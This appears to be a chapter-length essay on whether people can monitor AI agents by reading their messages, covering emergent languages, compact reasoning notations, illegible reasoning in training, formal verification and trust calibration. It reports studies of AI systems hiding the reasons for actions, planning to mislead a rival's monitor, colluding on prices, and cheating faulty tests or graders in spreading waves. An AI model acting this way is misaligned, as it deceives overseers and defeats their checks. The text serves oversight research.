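In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026) used a referential game with ten pictures to test whether models could communicate more efficiently than in English. They gave the models instructions but no further training, so the results show what models can do on request, not what reward would lead them to do. The models, such as GPT-4o, date from 2024 and 2025 and are much weaker than current ones.

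When the researchers asked for ordinary English but allowed only one word, GPT-4o made up a word for 46% of flags, 14% of photographs and 64% of scenes with simple geometric objects. Another model, Qwen2-VL, never made up words. Some of the invented words have meanings that are easy to guess, such as "Surfdog" for a photograph, but others, such as "Zylo", do not. GPT-4o almost stopped inventing words when it was allowed two, so the one-word limit seems to have been the cause.

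In the main efficiency test, the researchers told the sender to develop a concise language for the pictures. With descriptions of about ten characters, GPT-4o agents identified 89% of flags using their invented language, compared with 79% using ordinary English. Each figure comes from 300 rounds, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The invented languages also did better on photographs at every length the researchers tried. The paper doesn't report the same consistent advantage for the geometric scenes, where a single word often couldn't describe several objects.

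These languages had very small dictionaries. GPT-4o's averaged 10.6 entries for ten pictures, so it had roughly given each picture a name. One dictionary defined "Sunface" as a sun with a face on a light blue and white striped background. A person with that entry could immediately understand a message that used the word, but a sender that names the pictures it is shown needs a new dictionary for the next set.

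Carmeli and colleagues also asked 15 people to act as receivers without a dictionary. With synthetic flags, people were right 85% of the time when the descriptions were in ordinary English and 43% of the time when they were in the efficient language. Guessing would give 10%. The drop overstates the effect of the invented words, because the English descriptions could have five words and the efficient ones had only one. Length also affects accuracy within ordinary English. In the flag games between GPT-4o agents, accuracy fell from 94% to 78% when the limit was one word instead of five. Limiting the English descriptions to one word would make the test with people fairer, and giving them the dictionary would make it more useful for monitoring.

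In *When LLMs Develop Languages*, Pei, Huang and Wang (2026) had models develop compact notations for reasoning. They gave a model worked examples and had it design a notation for solving such problems in fewer tokens (the words or pieces of words that models read and write). They tried each notation on new problems, kept the solutions that were both correct and short, and had the model use them to design the next generation of notations. After five generations, a model could choose one notation for an easy question or combine several for a hard one, feeding the output of each step into the next. The "agents" were separate runs of a model with different examples, so the process is closer to developing a shared shorthand for reasoning than to conversation.

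The table compares the notations with ordinary step-by-step reasoning in English:

| Model and test | Accuracy, English | Accuracy, compact notation | Tokens, English | Tokens, compact notation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, MATH-500 | 89.3% | 89.4% | 845 | 206 |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME (harder competition mathematics) | 46.8% | 45.2% | 4,572 | 2,038 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B version), MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 71.1% | 70.3% | 1,789 | 356 |
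| DeepSeek-R1 (8B version), AIME | 86.2% | 82.5% | 8,190 | 2,979 |
| Llama 3 8B, AIME | 6.1% | 6.2% | 1,705 | 1,035 |

The paper's abstract gives token savings of three to six times, but they range from about 1.6 to 5 times across the models and tests in its main comparison. Accuracy was usually close to that of ordinary reasoning, with some clear losses on hard mathematics. The token counts leave out the instructions for each notation, which add 500 to 2,000 tokens that the model must read. Reading tokens is cheaper than writing them, and a system can store the instructions for reuse, so it still saves overall when it answers many questions.

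This is better evidence than the treasure experiment that readable language has drawbacks. The main one is length, which matters to companies because every token takes computing time. Nothing in the selection process favoured notations that people could follow. A plain-language summary of *When LLMs Develop Languages* describes the aim as languages that models can read "without caring about human readability".

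These notations are in one respect easier to audit than the codes of agents trained from scratch, because each comes with a written card that lists its symbols, its rules and what each symbol is supposed to do. But a model wrote the card, and someone would have to check that models use the symbols as it describes. The notations were also somewhat specific to the models that developed them, since accuracy generally fell when a different model used them.

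Pei and colleagues acknowledge that compact notation could make human auditing harder. They suggest that a large model reason in shorthand and a smaller model write an explanation people can read. This would bring back the problem with translators, since the smaller model can write a fluent explanation without understanding the shorthand.

### Illegible reasoning during training

A model can also develop shorthand when nobody asks for it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards, describes a review of several hundred thousand training transcripts. Other Claude models summarised the transcripts, and researchers read the summaries and related transcripts. The most notable finding was that the model's reasoning became illegible in a few training environments during long attempts at a task, as it began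 to use invented jargon, unusual punctuation and emojis.

The most extreme case was a card puzzle. Near the end of training, the model started in understandable language, but in most of the long attempts its reasoning gradually became incomprehensible. A published extract consists largely of card names, arrows, hyphens and skulls, with a German "verdammt" (damn) in the middle. Someone who knows card games might guess that "K♣→t2" means moving the king of clubs to the second column, but few people could follow the reasoning.

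This was the model's own working, not a message to another agent, so it isn't an emergent language in the usual sense. Still, the reasons that language drifts may help explain it. If reward depends on solving the puzzle and only the model uses the notation, little keeps that notation close to English.

The model typically returned to a more normal style shortly before it used a tool or answered a person, so someone who saw only those outputs could not have told that the reasoning was unreadable. Anthropic also reports that the finished model's reasoning is somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models, and on rare occasions almost completely illegible. The review found little sign of deceptive behaviour and no sign of unexpected coherent goals, so illegible reasoning isn't evidence of bad intentions, though it makes them harder to rule out by reading.

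### Why readable English may not explain an action

Even when every word is clear, the text may leave out what caused the action. A language model produces each token through a large computation inside the network, and the text does not record that computation. A model can therefore work something out without writing it down, just as a person can know that 7 × 8 is 56 without listing any steps. It can also give a plausible reason for a choice that had a different cause. For example, it can write "I stopped because the work was complete" whether or not that is why it stopped.

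Anthropic looked for such gaps by comparing Mythos 5's internal activity with its text. In some cases the model stopped a task early and its internal activity indicated that the reason was fatigue or a limited token budget, but its text mentioned neither. In others it was polite to a user whom it internally registered as abusive. The model also sometimes considered how a grader might score its work, but almost never wrote this down. These findings depend on methods for interpreting a network's internal states, and Denamganaï's results show that such interpretations can lose or distort details. The findings are still a good reason not to treat the text as a complete record.

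The written reasoning remains informative. Anthropic gave several models mathematics and physics questions that have only a few known routes to the answer, and checked whether models that answered correctly had written out one of those routes. Mythos 5 did about as well as earlier Claude models. But in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, Mythos 5 followed instructions about what its reasoning should or should not contain 64% of the time, compared with 30% for Claude Opus 4.8. Its written reasoning therefore depends partly on what it has been told to include or leave out.

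The institute also found that Mythos 5 can often complete tasks without writing out any reasoning. The institute's results suggest that the model will be harder to monitor than Anthropic's other models. Anthropic agrees that Mythos 5 is probably harder to monitor than recent Opus models, but found it about as easy to monitor as the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, or slightly easier.

Messages between agents may reveal even less than private reasoning, because an agent needs to include only what its partner can use. Suppose a language model controls one of the rescue robots and sends its partner the message "Turning back because of smoke." The operator understands the message, and there is smoke. But the robot's battery is also low, and the model may have turned back for that reason without mentioning it. The operator would then wrongly expect the robot to go on once the smoke cleared.

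## How a reading can be tested beyond the cases it was built on

The fourth premise is that a reading that fits the messages so far will also hold in new cases. Past messages alone can't settle this, as the example of "square" and "red square" showed, so the reader has to use the dictionary to make predictions and check them.

### What counts as a verified reading

A reading is verified when it has correctly predicted both what the sender sends in a given situation and what the receiver does when it gets a given message. These predictions must hold in cases the reading's author did not use to build it, including some where someone deliberately changed the messages. Changing the messages can expose receivers that act on something else, like the robot that followed its partner's headlamp.

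The reader must fix the dictionary before the test and write down each prediction before seeing the result. A reader who corrects an entry after a failure has used that case to build the dictionary, and needs new cases to test the revised version. Each entry must also be able to fail, so K can't be defined as whatever the sender sends before its partner moves forward.

Tests verify a reading only for specific agents at a specific stage of their training, in certain kinds of situation, and with a certain error rate. If the rescue robots' dictionary passes its tests in dry buildings, the operator has verified it only for dry buildings.

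### Testing the sender and the receiver

The simplest test is to show the sender new situations and predict its messages. Wrong predictions can refute the dictionary's account of when the sender uses each symbol, and the test is more severe when the situations are less familiar. *The Grammar of Emergent Languages* (2020) collected the distinct messages that agents sent for 40,000 images, worked out a grammar from 90% of them, and checked it on the other 10%. This would expose a grammar that merely listed its examples, but all the messages came from the same sender and the same kind of picture. If the operator split the rescue robots' log this way, the dictionary would still be untested on flooded buildings, because the log contains none.

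The agents' success on new inputs doesn't show that a reading of their messages will also hold for those inputs. *Defending Compositionality in Emergent Languages* (2022) describes experiments in which agents did well on unseen inputs even though their messages scored low on measures of compositional structure. In one experiment, the researchers wrote the messages themselves, and a non-compositional code sometimes worked better on new inputs than a compositional one. A reader who expected one symbol for "blue" and another for "square" could therefore mispredict the messages even when the agents succeeded.

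Another test leaves out the sender. The reader composes a message from the dictionary, predicts what the receiver will do, and sends it. This shows whether the receiver's response matches the dictionary, while replacing a message shows only whether the receiver responds to it. When Lipinski and colleagues tried this test with messages built from separate parts, the average was 30%, but the standard deviation between pairs of agents was 21 percentage points, so the average is a poor guide to any particular pair.

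A composed message can fail because the dictionary is wrong about one of its parts, or because the sender never combines those parts, so the receiver has had no practice with the combination. The operator can't use the message to direct the robots in either case, but only a wrong dictionary entry would cause the operator to misread the sender.

### Changing partners

Cross-play, or pairing agents from separate training runs, can refute the claim that a code is general to a task rather than specific to one pair. Chauhan and Bera used it on a task where a drone guides a ground vehicle to one of four sectors. They tried the drone from each of 25 pairs with every other pair's vehicle, for a total of 600 combinations. The original pairs succeeded 98.0% of the time and the mixed pairs 14.4%.

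The mixed pairs would have done better without any messages. Chauhan and Bera also programmed a vehicle to drive to a sector without help from the drone. It had time to reach only one sector but could sense the goal once it was close, and it succeeded 24.2% of the time.

Chauhan and Bera tested whether the codes differed only in their labels, so that one pair's A did the same job as another pair's C. If so, one of the 24 ways to match four symbols with four others would make the old dictionary usable again, and the earlier result would matter less to a reader. Using one relabelling for each combination of agents closed 17% of the gap between 14.4% and 98.0%, which would raise success to only about 29%. A control with shuffled labels closed 9% of the gap, so part of even this small gain probably had nothing to do with meaning.

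Chauhan and Bera also tried a relabelling that could vary with the circumstances, since their theory predicted that this would work for the best possible codes. It closed only 15% of the gap. With 95% confidence, at least 77% of the gap remained after the best relabelling they could construct. Another relabelling might still work. Most episodes ended early, so they had to estimate some of the matches for later circumstances from an average of only two or nine time steps.

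A simple dictionary that translated each symbol into a sector was right 53.5% of the time for the pair it came from, compared with 44.5% for always naming the most common sector. For other pairs, it was right 27.1% of the time, or 41.6% after relabelling. Always naming the most common sector would have been more accurate for those pairs. A dictionary learned from one run is therefore best treated as a description of that run.

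Separately trained agents can sometimes understand each other when their messages aren't arbitrary. In *Drawing with Strangers* (Kim, 2026), agents communicated by drawing lines, and the receiver had to pick the right image out of ten. Kim trained 16 groups separately and tested them on each other's sketches. When each group was a single agent that communicated with itself, agents from other groups picked the right handwritten digit 23% of the time. With 256 agents in each group, they did so 90% of the time, close to the 95% achieved within groups. On small photographs, the success rate between groups rose from 16% to 46% as the groups grew from one agent to 64.

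The larger groups drew sketches that looked more like the images, so unfamiliar agents could use the resemblance to interpret them, which they could not do with arbitrary symbols. But Kim reports that even these sketches "remain highly abstract to the human eye", so agents that understand unfamiliar agents may still be hard for people to understand.

Agents from the same training group are an easier case, as the experiment with a third agent showed. *From Grunts to Lexicons* (2025) proves a similar result for groups that coordinate nearly perfectly, assuming that coordination depends on compatible languages. The proof doesn't imply that another group would develop the same language.

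### Testing again after further training

Further training can make a verified reading out of date. In Chauhan and Bera's runs, the sender effectively used only one symbol for roughly the first 2 million training steps. The channel looked like a failure at 38% success, but it reached 98% by 13 million steps. Someone who inspected the code early on might have correctly concluded that the symbols conveyed nothing, but that conclusion would soon have been wrong.

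Reusing the old test scenes helps when the operator repeats the checks after more training, because a different message for the same scene is direct evidence that the code has changed. The operator also needs new scenes, because the old ones would miss a change that affects only situations they don't include.

There may not always be a clear moment to repeat the tests. Samiei and colleagues propose a sender that adjusts its messages after deployment, when it encounters more complex inputs, without further practice with the receiver. This could make communication more reliable, but it could also make the dictionary inaccurate in the middle of a search.

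### An audit with invented numbers

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose the rescue robots now use messages of two symbols. The first gives a direction (ahead, left or right) and the second gives what is there (nothing, rubble, water or a survivor). There are 12 possible messages, and nine of them appear in the log. The operator builds a dictionary from the log and tests it:

| What the dictionary had to predict | Correct predictions | Score |
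|---|---|---|
| The sender's messages in the log | 4,900 of 5,000 | 98% |
| The sender's messages in new buildings | 364 of 400 | 91% |
| The receiver's moves after newly composed messages | 186 of 300 | 62% |
| Messages from a sender trained in another run | 36 of 400 | 9% |

The 98% score shows only that the dictionary summarizes the log well. Even this may be less impressive than it looks if most of the logged messages reported a clear cell ahead.

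The score of 91% is evidence about new cases, with a 95% confidence interval of about 88% to 94% if the 400 scenes are independent. Water is rare in the log, but the operator deliberately included 80 scenes with it. The dictionary was right in 48 of those (60%) and in 316 of the other 320 (99%). These separate figures are more useful than the 91%, which depends on how many water scenes the operator chose. The operator can reasonably use the dictionary to interpret reports of rubble, survivors and clear cells in similar buildings, but not reports of water.

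The 62% is an average over three messages with very different results. The operator composed the three messages that were missing from the log and sent each one 100 times in a simulator. The receiver moved as predicted 96 times after "survivor on the left", 88 times after "survivor on the right", and only twice after "water on the right". The other 98 times it received the third message, it turned right, towards the water. The operator could consider using the first two messages to direct the robot in similar situations but should never use the third. The 300 trials tested only three new combinations, so they are weak evidence about whether new combinations work in general.

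The dictionary scored only 9% with the other sender, and a dictionary with shuffled entries would score about 8%, so the dictionary is useless for that sender. The operator must build and test a new one before working with that sender, but the result doesn't count against the reading of the original pair.

The operator's reading of the nine logged messages is still unverified, because the tests so far haven't covered how the receiver responds to them. The next step would be to send each one in place of the message the sender chose and see whether the receiver moves as the dictionary predicts.

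### What 300 clean tests show

Suppose the operator leaves out water, tests the dictionary 300 more times, and finds no failures. The failure rate could still be above zero. If the rate is p and the tests are independent, the probability of no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% for n = 300 and p = 1%. So if the true rate were 1% or more, the operator would have had at least a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

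In general, after n independent tests with no failures, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. This rule of three comes from setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for the failure rate p, using the fact that the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends the rule to surgeons, who might otherwise assume that a technique is safe because it has not yet harmed any of their patients.

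A failure rate of 1% may be too high for the operator. If the robots exchange 200 messages in a search and each has an independent 1% chance of being misread, the chance of at least one misreading is about 87%. To lower the limit to one in 10,000, the operator would need about 30,000 tests with no misreadings.

The tests also have to be independent. Suppose the operator ran 30 tests in each of ten buildings, and the dictionary tends to work either throughout a building or not at all. The 300 tests are then worth little more than ten. With ten clean tests, the exact upper limit is about 26%. (*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises using the 3/n approximation only for samples larger than 30.)

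*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm. If the operator records only whether the robots found the survivor, a test in which a message was misread but did no damage will count as error-free.

Most importantly, the limit applies only to situations like those the operator sampled, so three hundred tests without a failure in dry buildings put no limit on the failure rate in flooded ones.

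### How rare messages escape

A random sample can miss a rare message. If the sender uses a message once in 1,000 times, the probability that it never appears in 300 tests is about 74%. The operator might correctly conclude that fewer than 1% of all messages are misread, even if this message is misread every time.

The reader may not be able to work out the missing entry from the others, either. In the number game of Lipinski and colleagues, scenes with the target at or next to either end of the sequence made up only 1–2% of the data. More than 90% of the pairs developed special messages for these scenes. In one run, the sender used the symbol 22 only in the message 22-22-22, which meant the target came last. A reader whose sample lacked such scenes would never have seen the symbol.

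The operator can fix this for the receiver by testing every message equally often, however rare it is. Sending each of the 12 messages 300 times would take 3,600 tests. Any message that passed all its tests would have its own limit of 1%, again only for the situations tested. The sender is harder to test because the operator has to find the scenes that make it send a rare message, and may not know what they are.

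Agents built on language models have the same problem on a larger scale. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) notes that test sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of questions, while models in use answer billions a day. It describes a method that estimates how likely each test question is to produce a particular bad response, then uses the highest probabilities to predict the highest in a much larger set of questions. When the researchers used 900 questions to predict the risk for 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

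This is impressive for such a small sample, but it still relies on the test questions resembling later ones. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) warns that such forecasts may be inaccurate if a deployed system encounters a rare kind of input that the test set lacks.

### Proving a property instead of sampling it

Formal verification proves mathematically that a property holds for every input in a stated range. Suppose a simple sender measures the distance d, in metres, to an obstacle and sends whichever symbol has the higher score. The score for L is 4 − d and the score for K is 1 + d. If d is between 0 and 1, L scores at least 3 and K at most 2, so the sender will send L at every distance in that range, including those nobody has tested.

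Real networks need specialised software. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report on an annual contest for such programs. Each problem consists of a network, a range of inputs, a condition on the outputs and a time limit. The program has to prove that the condition always holds or find an input that violates it. It gains 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for an incorrect one. The networks in the 2025 contest ranged from about 100 parameters (adjustable weights) to 138 million.

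Programs that can handle networks of these sizes may still prove only narrow claims about them. For the largest network, an image classifier, the problems involved small changes to particular pictures, sometimes to just one pixel. A comparable result for the rescue robots might be that the sender sends L for every slightly altered version of one photograph of a blocked doorway. Proving that it sends L for every blocked doorway would require a mathematical description of all the images that show one, which nobody has.

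Agents with memory are harder to verify because their actions also depend on what they have already seen. Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove that calculating exactly how often such an agent would misbehave is #P-hard, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist. In their experiments, an exact method failed to finish within 45 minutes for one agent on a 16×16 grid with a memory of only 12 numbers.

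They therefore estimated the rate by sampling memory states that the agent could plausibly reach. In a task where two agents had to push a box together on a 20×20 grid, the estimated rate of failing to push when they should was 1.73%, with a margin of error of 2.12 percentage points at 99% confidence. The true rate could therefore be anywhere from near zero to almost 4%. They acknowledge that measuring very rare failures would require very large samples, as with the rule of three.

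*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) provides the most relevant current result for communicating agents. Farooq and Iqbal studied teams of three, five and seven simulated drones that had to reach three targets on a 20×20 grid. Each drone could send one of 128 learned codes to others nearby. Verifying the drones' neural networks directly was impractical, so Farooq and Iqbal trained a decision tree, a long series of yes-or-no questions, to imitate each network. With five drones, the trees chose the same action as the networks 97.9% of the time. A program called a model checker then used a mathematical model of the trees and the grid to calculate the probability of events such as a collision.

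The five-drone team met 16 of the 18 requirements, including all five for safety. The calculated probability of a collision was 0.3%, below the limit of 1%. The team failed a requirement to reach all three targets within 200 steps at least half the time, and another about dividing up the work. The calculation took 18 minutes for three drones, 52 minutes for five, and 3 hours 46 minutes for seven, whose model had 9.87 million states. Farooq and Iqbal say teams of more than seven or eight drones would need a different way to break up the problem.

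Discrete messages made verification easier. When the drones learned to send continuous messages, the trees imitated them less accurately, at about 85% or 86%, and the calculation took three to four times as long.

These results don't prove that the drones' actual networks are safe. The calculation treated the drones two at a time and estimated from simulations how the others would behave. The trees also disagree with the networks 2.1% of the time. If every disagreement could cause a collision, the upper bound on the probability of a collision over 200 steps would be 0.003 + 200 × 0.021, or about 4.2, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. Farooq and Iqbal instead ran the networks in 10,000 simulated episodes and found collisions in 0.2% of them. This is good evidence that the result for the trees carries over to the networks, but a sample of episodes can't prove it.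 The result also assumes that the drones start at random positions, and a team that starts close together could be less safe.

The safety requirements concern where the drones go, so Farooq and Iqbal could check them without a dictionary of the 128 codes. But one of the cooperation requirements depends on a reading of the code for "found", which a teammate should send within ten steps of a drone finding a target. If the drones use that code for something else, the model checker could correctly calculate the probability that the teammate sends it without showing that the teammate knows about the target.

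## From understanding the messages to relying on the system

Suppose the rescue robots' dictionary has passed all its tests, so the operator can interpret every message and predict the receiver's response. The fifth premise is that this understanding is enough to judge the system. That premise failed in the example of the glass, which neither robot's camera could detect. Experiments with language models, whose messages are already in English, have shown several other ways it can fail.

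### What the messages leave out

An agent's messages may not reveal why it sent them. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three copies of a model had to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without knowing at first about the others. In several runs with Claude Mythos 5, the agents agreed to settle the conflict with a performance contest. The Rust agent looked for measures that the others would accept as neutral but that would probably favour Rust. In its private reasoning, it reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The others eventually conceded. Someone who read only the proposal would have understood it without learning why the agent chose those measures.

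A message can also be clear but false. In the same experiment, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 planned to make its Rust program identify itself as "typescript" so that a rival's monitoring software would mistake it for the rival's own program. In an invented language, a reader might take a lie like this as evidence that the dictionary is wrong, but English words keep their meaning when someone lies.

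Agents can coordinate without sending each other messages. Anthropic had three to eight agents with the same costs compete on price. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents still colluded, matching prices to the penny through a public listings board. If those prices count as messages, then so does any visible action, and understanding the messages means understanding everything the agents do.

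Copies of one model may not even need a listings board, because they tend to make the same choices. In one run, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate versions of a project the same name. In another experiment, agents shared a system with limited capacity and flooded it with requests, up to 30 per second. In one run, the system accepted 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests. An operator who monitored only the agents' conversations would have had no warning of this.

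### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents may also behave differently in a group than they do alone. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, counting an agent once for each round it played. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests had a wrong expected answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it tailored its code to pass the faulty test.

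In the team experiments, agents could open a shared file containing the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. In most conditions, the file also labelled code "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it hadn't. Some teams also had a chat, and a person could have read both the file and the chat.

Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. Only 7% of its agents cheated when they worked alone, but 94% did so after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. The teammate's example doesn't explain all of this difference, because the team instructions also said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid gave single agents that sentence and an empty file, 30 of 68 cheated. A fairer comparison keeps the instructions the same and varies only the number of accepted cheats in the file:

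| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

One accepted cheat had a large effect on all three models. But Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

Someone who understood the messages could have detected the cheating but might not have predicted how it would spread. When the cheater recommended its method in the chat, 53 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 of 84 when it said nothing. An honest agent's warning reduced the number to 18. However, once the cheat had been labelled "accepted" in the file, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the file cheated.

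A dictionary that correctly predicted how agents respond to "accepted" would have covered this effect, but only if someone had tested it on agents that could see an accepted cheat, since tests of agents working alone would have missed the effect.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see unlabelled code from six neighbours, and planted one cheater. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents gave no warnings. On a second problem, no agent cheated, so the effect depends on the task. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test.

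The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes Google DeepMind's account of a similar case, in which 100 agents worked together on 71 open problems. After about an hour, they had correctly solved 37. One agent then found a flaw in the automatic grader, and a way to exploit it spread through a shared library. Within 27 minutes, the agents had used it to get the other 34 problems marked as solved. Even a person who could understand every entry in the library would have had to read the right one within half an hour to catch this in time.

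### Testing behaviour instead

If reading the messages isn't enough, an operator could judge the system by its behaviour. Shen (2022) argues in *Trust in AI* that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, while the ability to run the system at will is both.

Shen treats an AI system as a function f that always gives the same output for the same input. (Any random numbers it uses count as part of the input.) A contract specifies the inputs it covers, the tasks that measure what f does with them, and a rule S that equals 1 if f succeeds and 0 if it fails. The system's trustworthiness is then

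P(S = 1 | B),

the probability that it will keep the contract, given the evidence B. This evidence consists of "behaviour certificates", each of which pairs an observation with a conclusion about what the system does. For the rescue robots, the observation might be that they finished 300 simulated searches of dry buildings without a collision, and the conclusion that collisions are rare in such buildings.

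Shen also distinguishes four levels of access. At level 0, people don't know the system exists. At level 1, they know about it but have limited ability to run it. At level 2, they can run it as often as they like on any input, and at level 3, they can also see how it works inside. If the system is the whole team of robots, the messages are part of its inner workings, so reading them counts as level 3 access.

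The argument for sufficiency is that a contract concerns only what the system does, and someone with level 2 access can run the system on any input and measure its performance on any task. That person can therefore gather evidence about any contract without examining the system's internals. Doctors already rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work.

The argument for necessity relies more on analogy. A programmer may trust a short program after reading it but will want to test a long one, and some programs have to be run before anyone can tell what they do. Shen limits this claim to "many real problems" and accepts that inspection may be enough for simple ones. Farooq and Iqbal's work with simulated drones supports the claim. Their proofs applied to decision trees that imitated the drones' networks, so they still had to run the networks.

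The best reply is that tests can't cover rare situations, or ones nobody thought to test. An operator who can run the robots on any input still needs to know which inputs to choose, and still needs a simulator with realistic floods. Shen concedes much of this. People may not have the relevant data before they use a system, and may then have to infer its behaviour from tests on other data. Even when testing is possible, it can take enormous effort.

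Shen also accepts that interpretability can require less data and is especially good at exposing faults. If an image classifier recognises chocolate sauce by looking for a spoon, people can predict that it will fail when there is no spoon. Similarly, an operator who sees K defined in a table as "my camera shows nothing in the cell ahead" might decide to test the robots with glass.

This reply shows that testing is enough only in principle, but reading the messages still isn't enough. A dictionary can also be wrong in unfamiliar situations, as with the deep water. Reading is most useful here for deciding what to test.

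The operator must also test the right system. If f is a single agent, the tests will miss effects like the ones Vaid found. If f is the whole team, its inputs include shared files and everything the agents have seen so far, which creates far too many combinations to test.

### People who learned an emergent code

People may not use readable messages in the way assumed in these arguments. Builders of multi-agent systems interviewed for *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026) suggested displaying the agents' communication to help users make sense of it. In *Exploring Human-AI Collaboration Using Mental Models of Early Adopters* (2025), one participant said that people who can see what a system is doing "are more likely to trust it". The participant was predicting an increase in trust, which could happen whether or not the system deserves it.

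Karten, Tucker and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams*, let people use a code that agents had invented. In the first experiment, a parent had up to 20 steps to find a lost child on a grid but could see only nearby cells. The child sent a token, a numbered symbol, to show where it was. The agents had learned nine tokens, each for a different patch of the grid.

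The researchers compared two kinds of token. Prototype tokens are points in a continuous space, and tokens close together in that space tended to refer to nearby parts of the grid. One-hot tokens are all equally far apart, so the distances between them give no clue to their meanings. Both groups saw the tokens laid out in the same pattern on a screen, but the one-hot tokens were assigned to positions in that pattern at random.

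The analysis included 76 of the 106 people recruited. Each played 20 rounds as the parent and 20 as the child, with an agent in the other role, and had to work out what the tokens meant. Teams took 12.74 steps on average with prototype tokens and 13.64 with one-hot tokens. The benefit came mainly from rounds when the person, as the child, sent the message (13.09 steps versus 14.54). When the person, as the parent, had to interpret the message, the difference was not statistically significant.

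An operator who monitors agents is in the parent's position, so the result is less encouraging for monitoring than for giving instructions. But steps measure understanding imperfectly. Karten and colleagues suggest that a human parent who gets an unhelpful message keeps exploring, whereas an agent does not. This could hide a difference in how well people understood the tokens.

They also report that people learned the prototype code faster, based on reaction times as the child, which fell more consistently over the session with prototype tokens. The researchers did not directly observe teams getting better with practice.

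In the second experiment, 126 people each drove a car across a junction with five to nine agents. None of the drivers could see the other cars, but software translated the agents' messages into warning triangles on the person's screen. People crossed safely in 74.6% of trials when the agents communicated at every step, 80.1% when they communicated about half the time, and 79.1% when they communicated about 30% of the time. More messages therefore didn't help, even in a form that people could understand. The evidence is weaker than it appears from the reported statistics, because the test treated 2,408 trials as independent although each person completed up to 20.

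Karten and colleagues measured success, progress and reaction time, but not trust. Their experiments show that people can work with a learned code, and that its structure can help them send messages. The experiments don't show whether people would have relied less on worse agents.

### Relying more and relying correctly

Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable a system is. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, trace this idea through research on automation, where too much trust led people to misuse machines and too little led them to ignore good ones. Measuring calibration requires at least how often people follow the system when it is right and how often they follow it when it is wrong, which would ideally be 100% and 0%. If both rates rise together, people are relying on the system more without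 becoming more selective about when to follow it.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, measured both. They asked 240 people whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced, and gave them advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Some saw only the overall advice, while others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications, written explanations, or both.

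| What people saw | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice only | 67.8% | 56.2% | 11.6 |
| With separate verdicts | 72.1% | 63.6% | 8.5 |
| With an explanation | 71.9% | 60.0% | 11.9 |
| With both | 77.4% | 64.6% | 12.8 |

With both additions, people followed the advice more often, by similar amounts whether it was right or wrong. Their accuracy still rose from 61.8% to 66.9%, because the advice was right 75% of the time. An experiment that measured only accuracy could therefore have made it seem that the extra information helped people spot bad advice.

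Seeing the separate verdicts made people follow the advice more, but only when the two verdicts agreed. In those cases, people corrected 25.0% of the system's errors, down from 37.5% without the verdicts. Yet Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the advice was equally accurate whether the verdicts agreed or not. Both verdicts also came from the same model. Similarly, an operator might feel reassured when two robots report that a cell is clear, even if the robots tend to make the same mistakes because they have identical networks and cameras.

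In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested five groups of 25 people. Each person judged eight AI answers, half of them wrong, to difficult science and mathematics questions. The researchers chose people who knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
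|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. But their figures suggest that the written reasoning also helped, since it greatly increased acceptance of right answers and left acceptance of wrong ones almost unchanged. With the summary, people accepted slightly more right answers and slightly fewer wrong ones. Each figure comes from only about 100 judgements, so differences of less than about 14 points could easily be due to chance, including the apparent reduction in wrong answers accepted with two-sided arguments.

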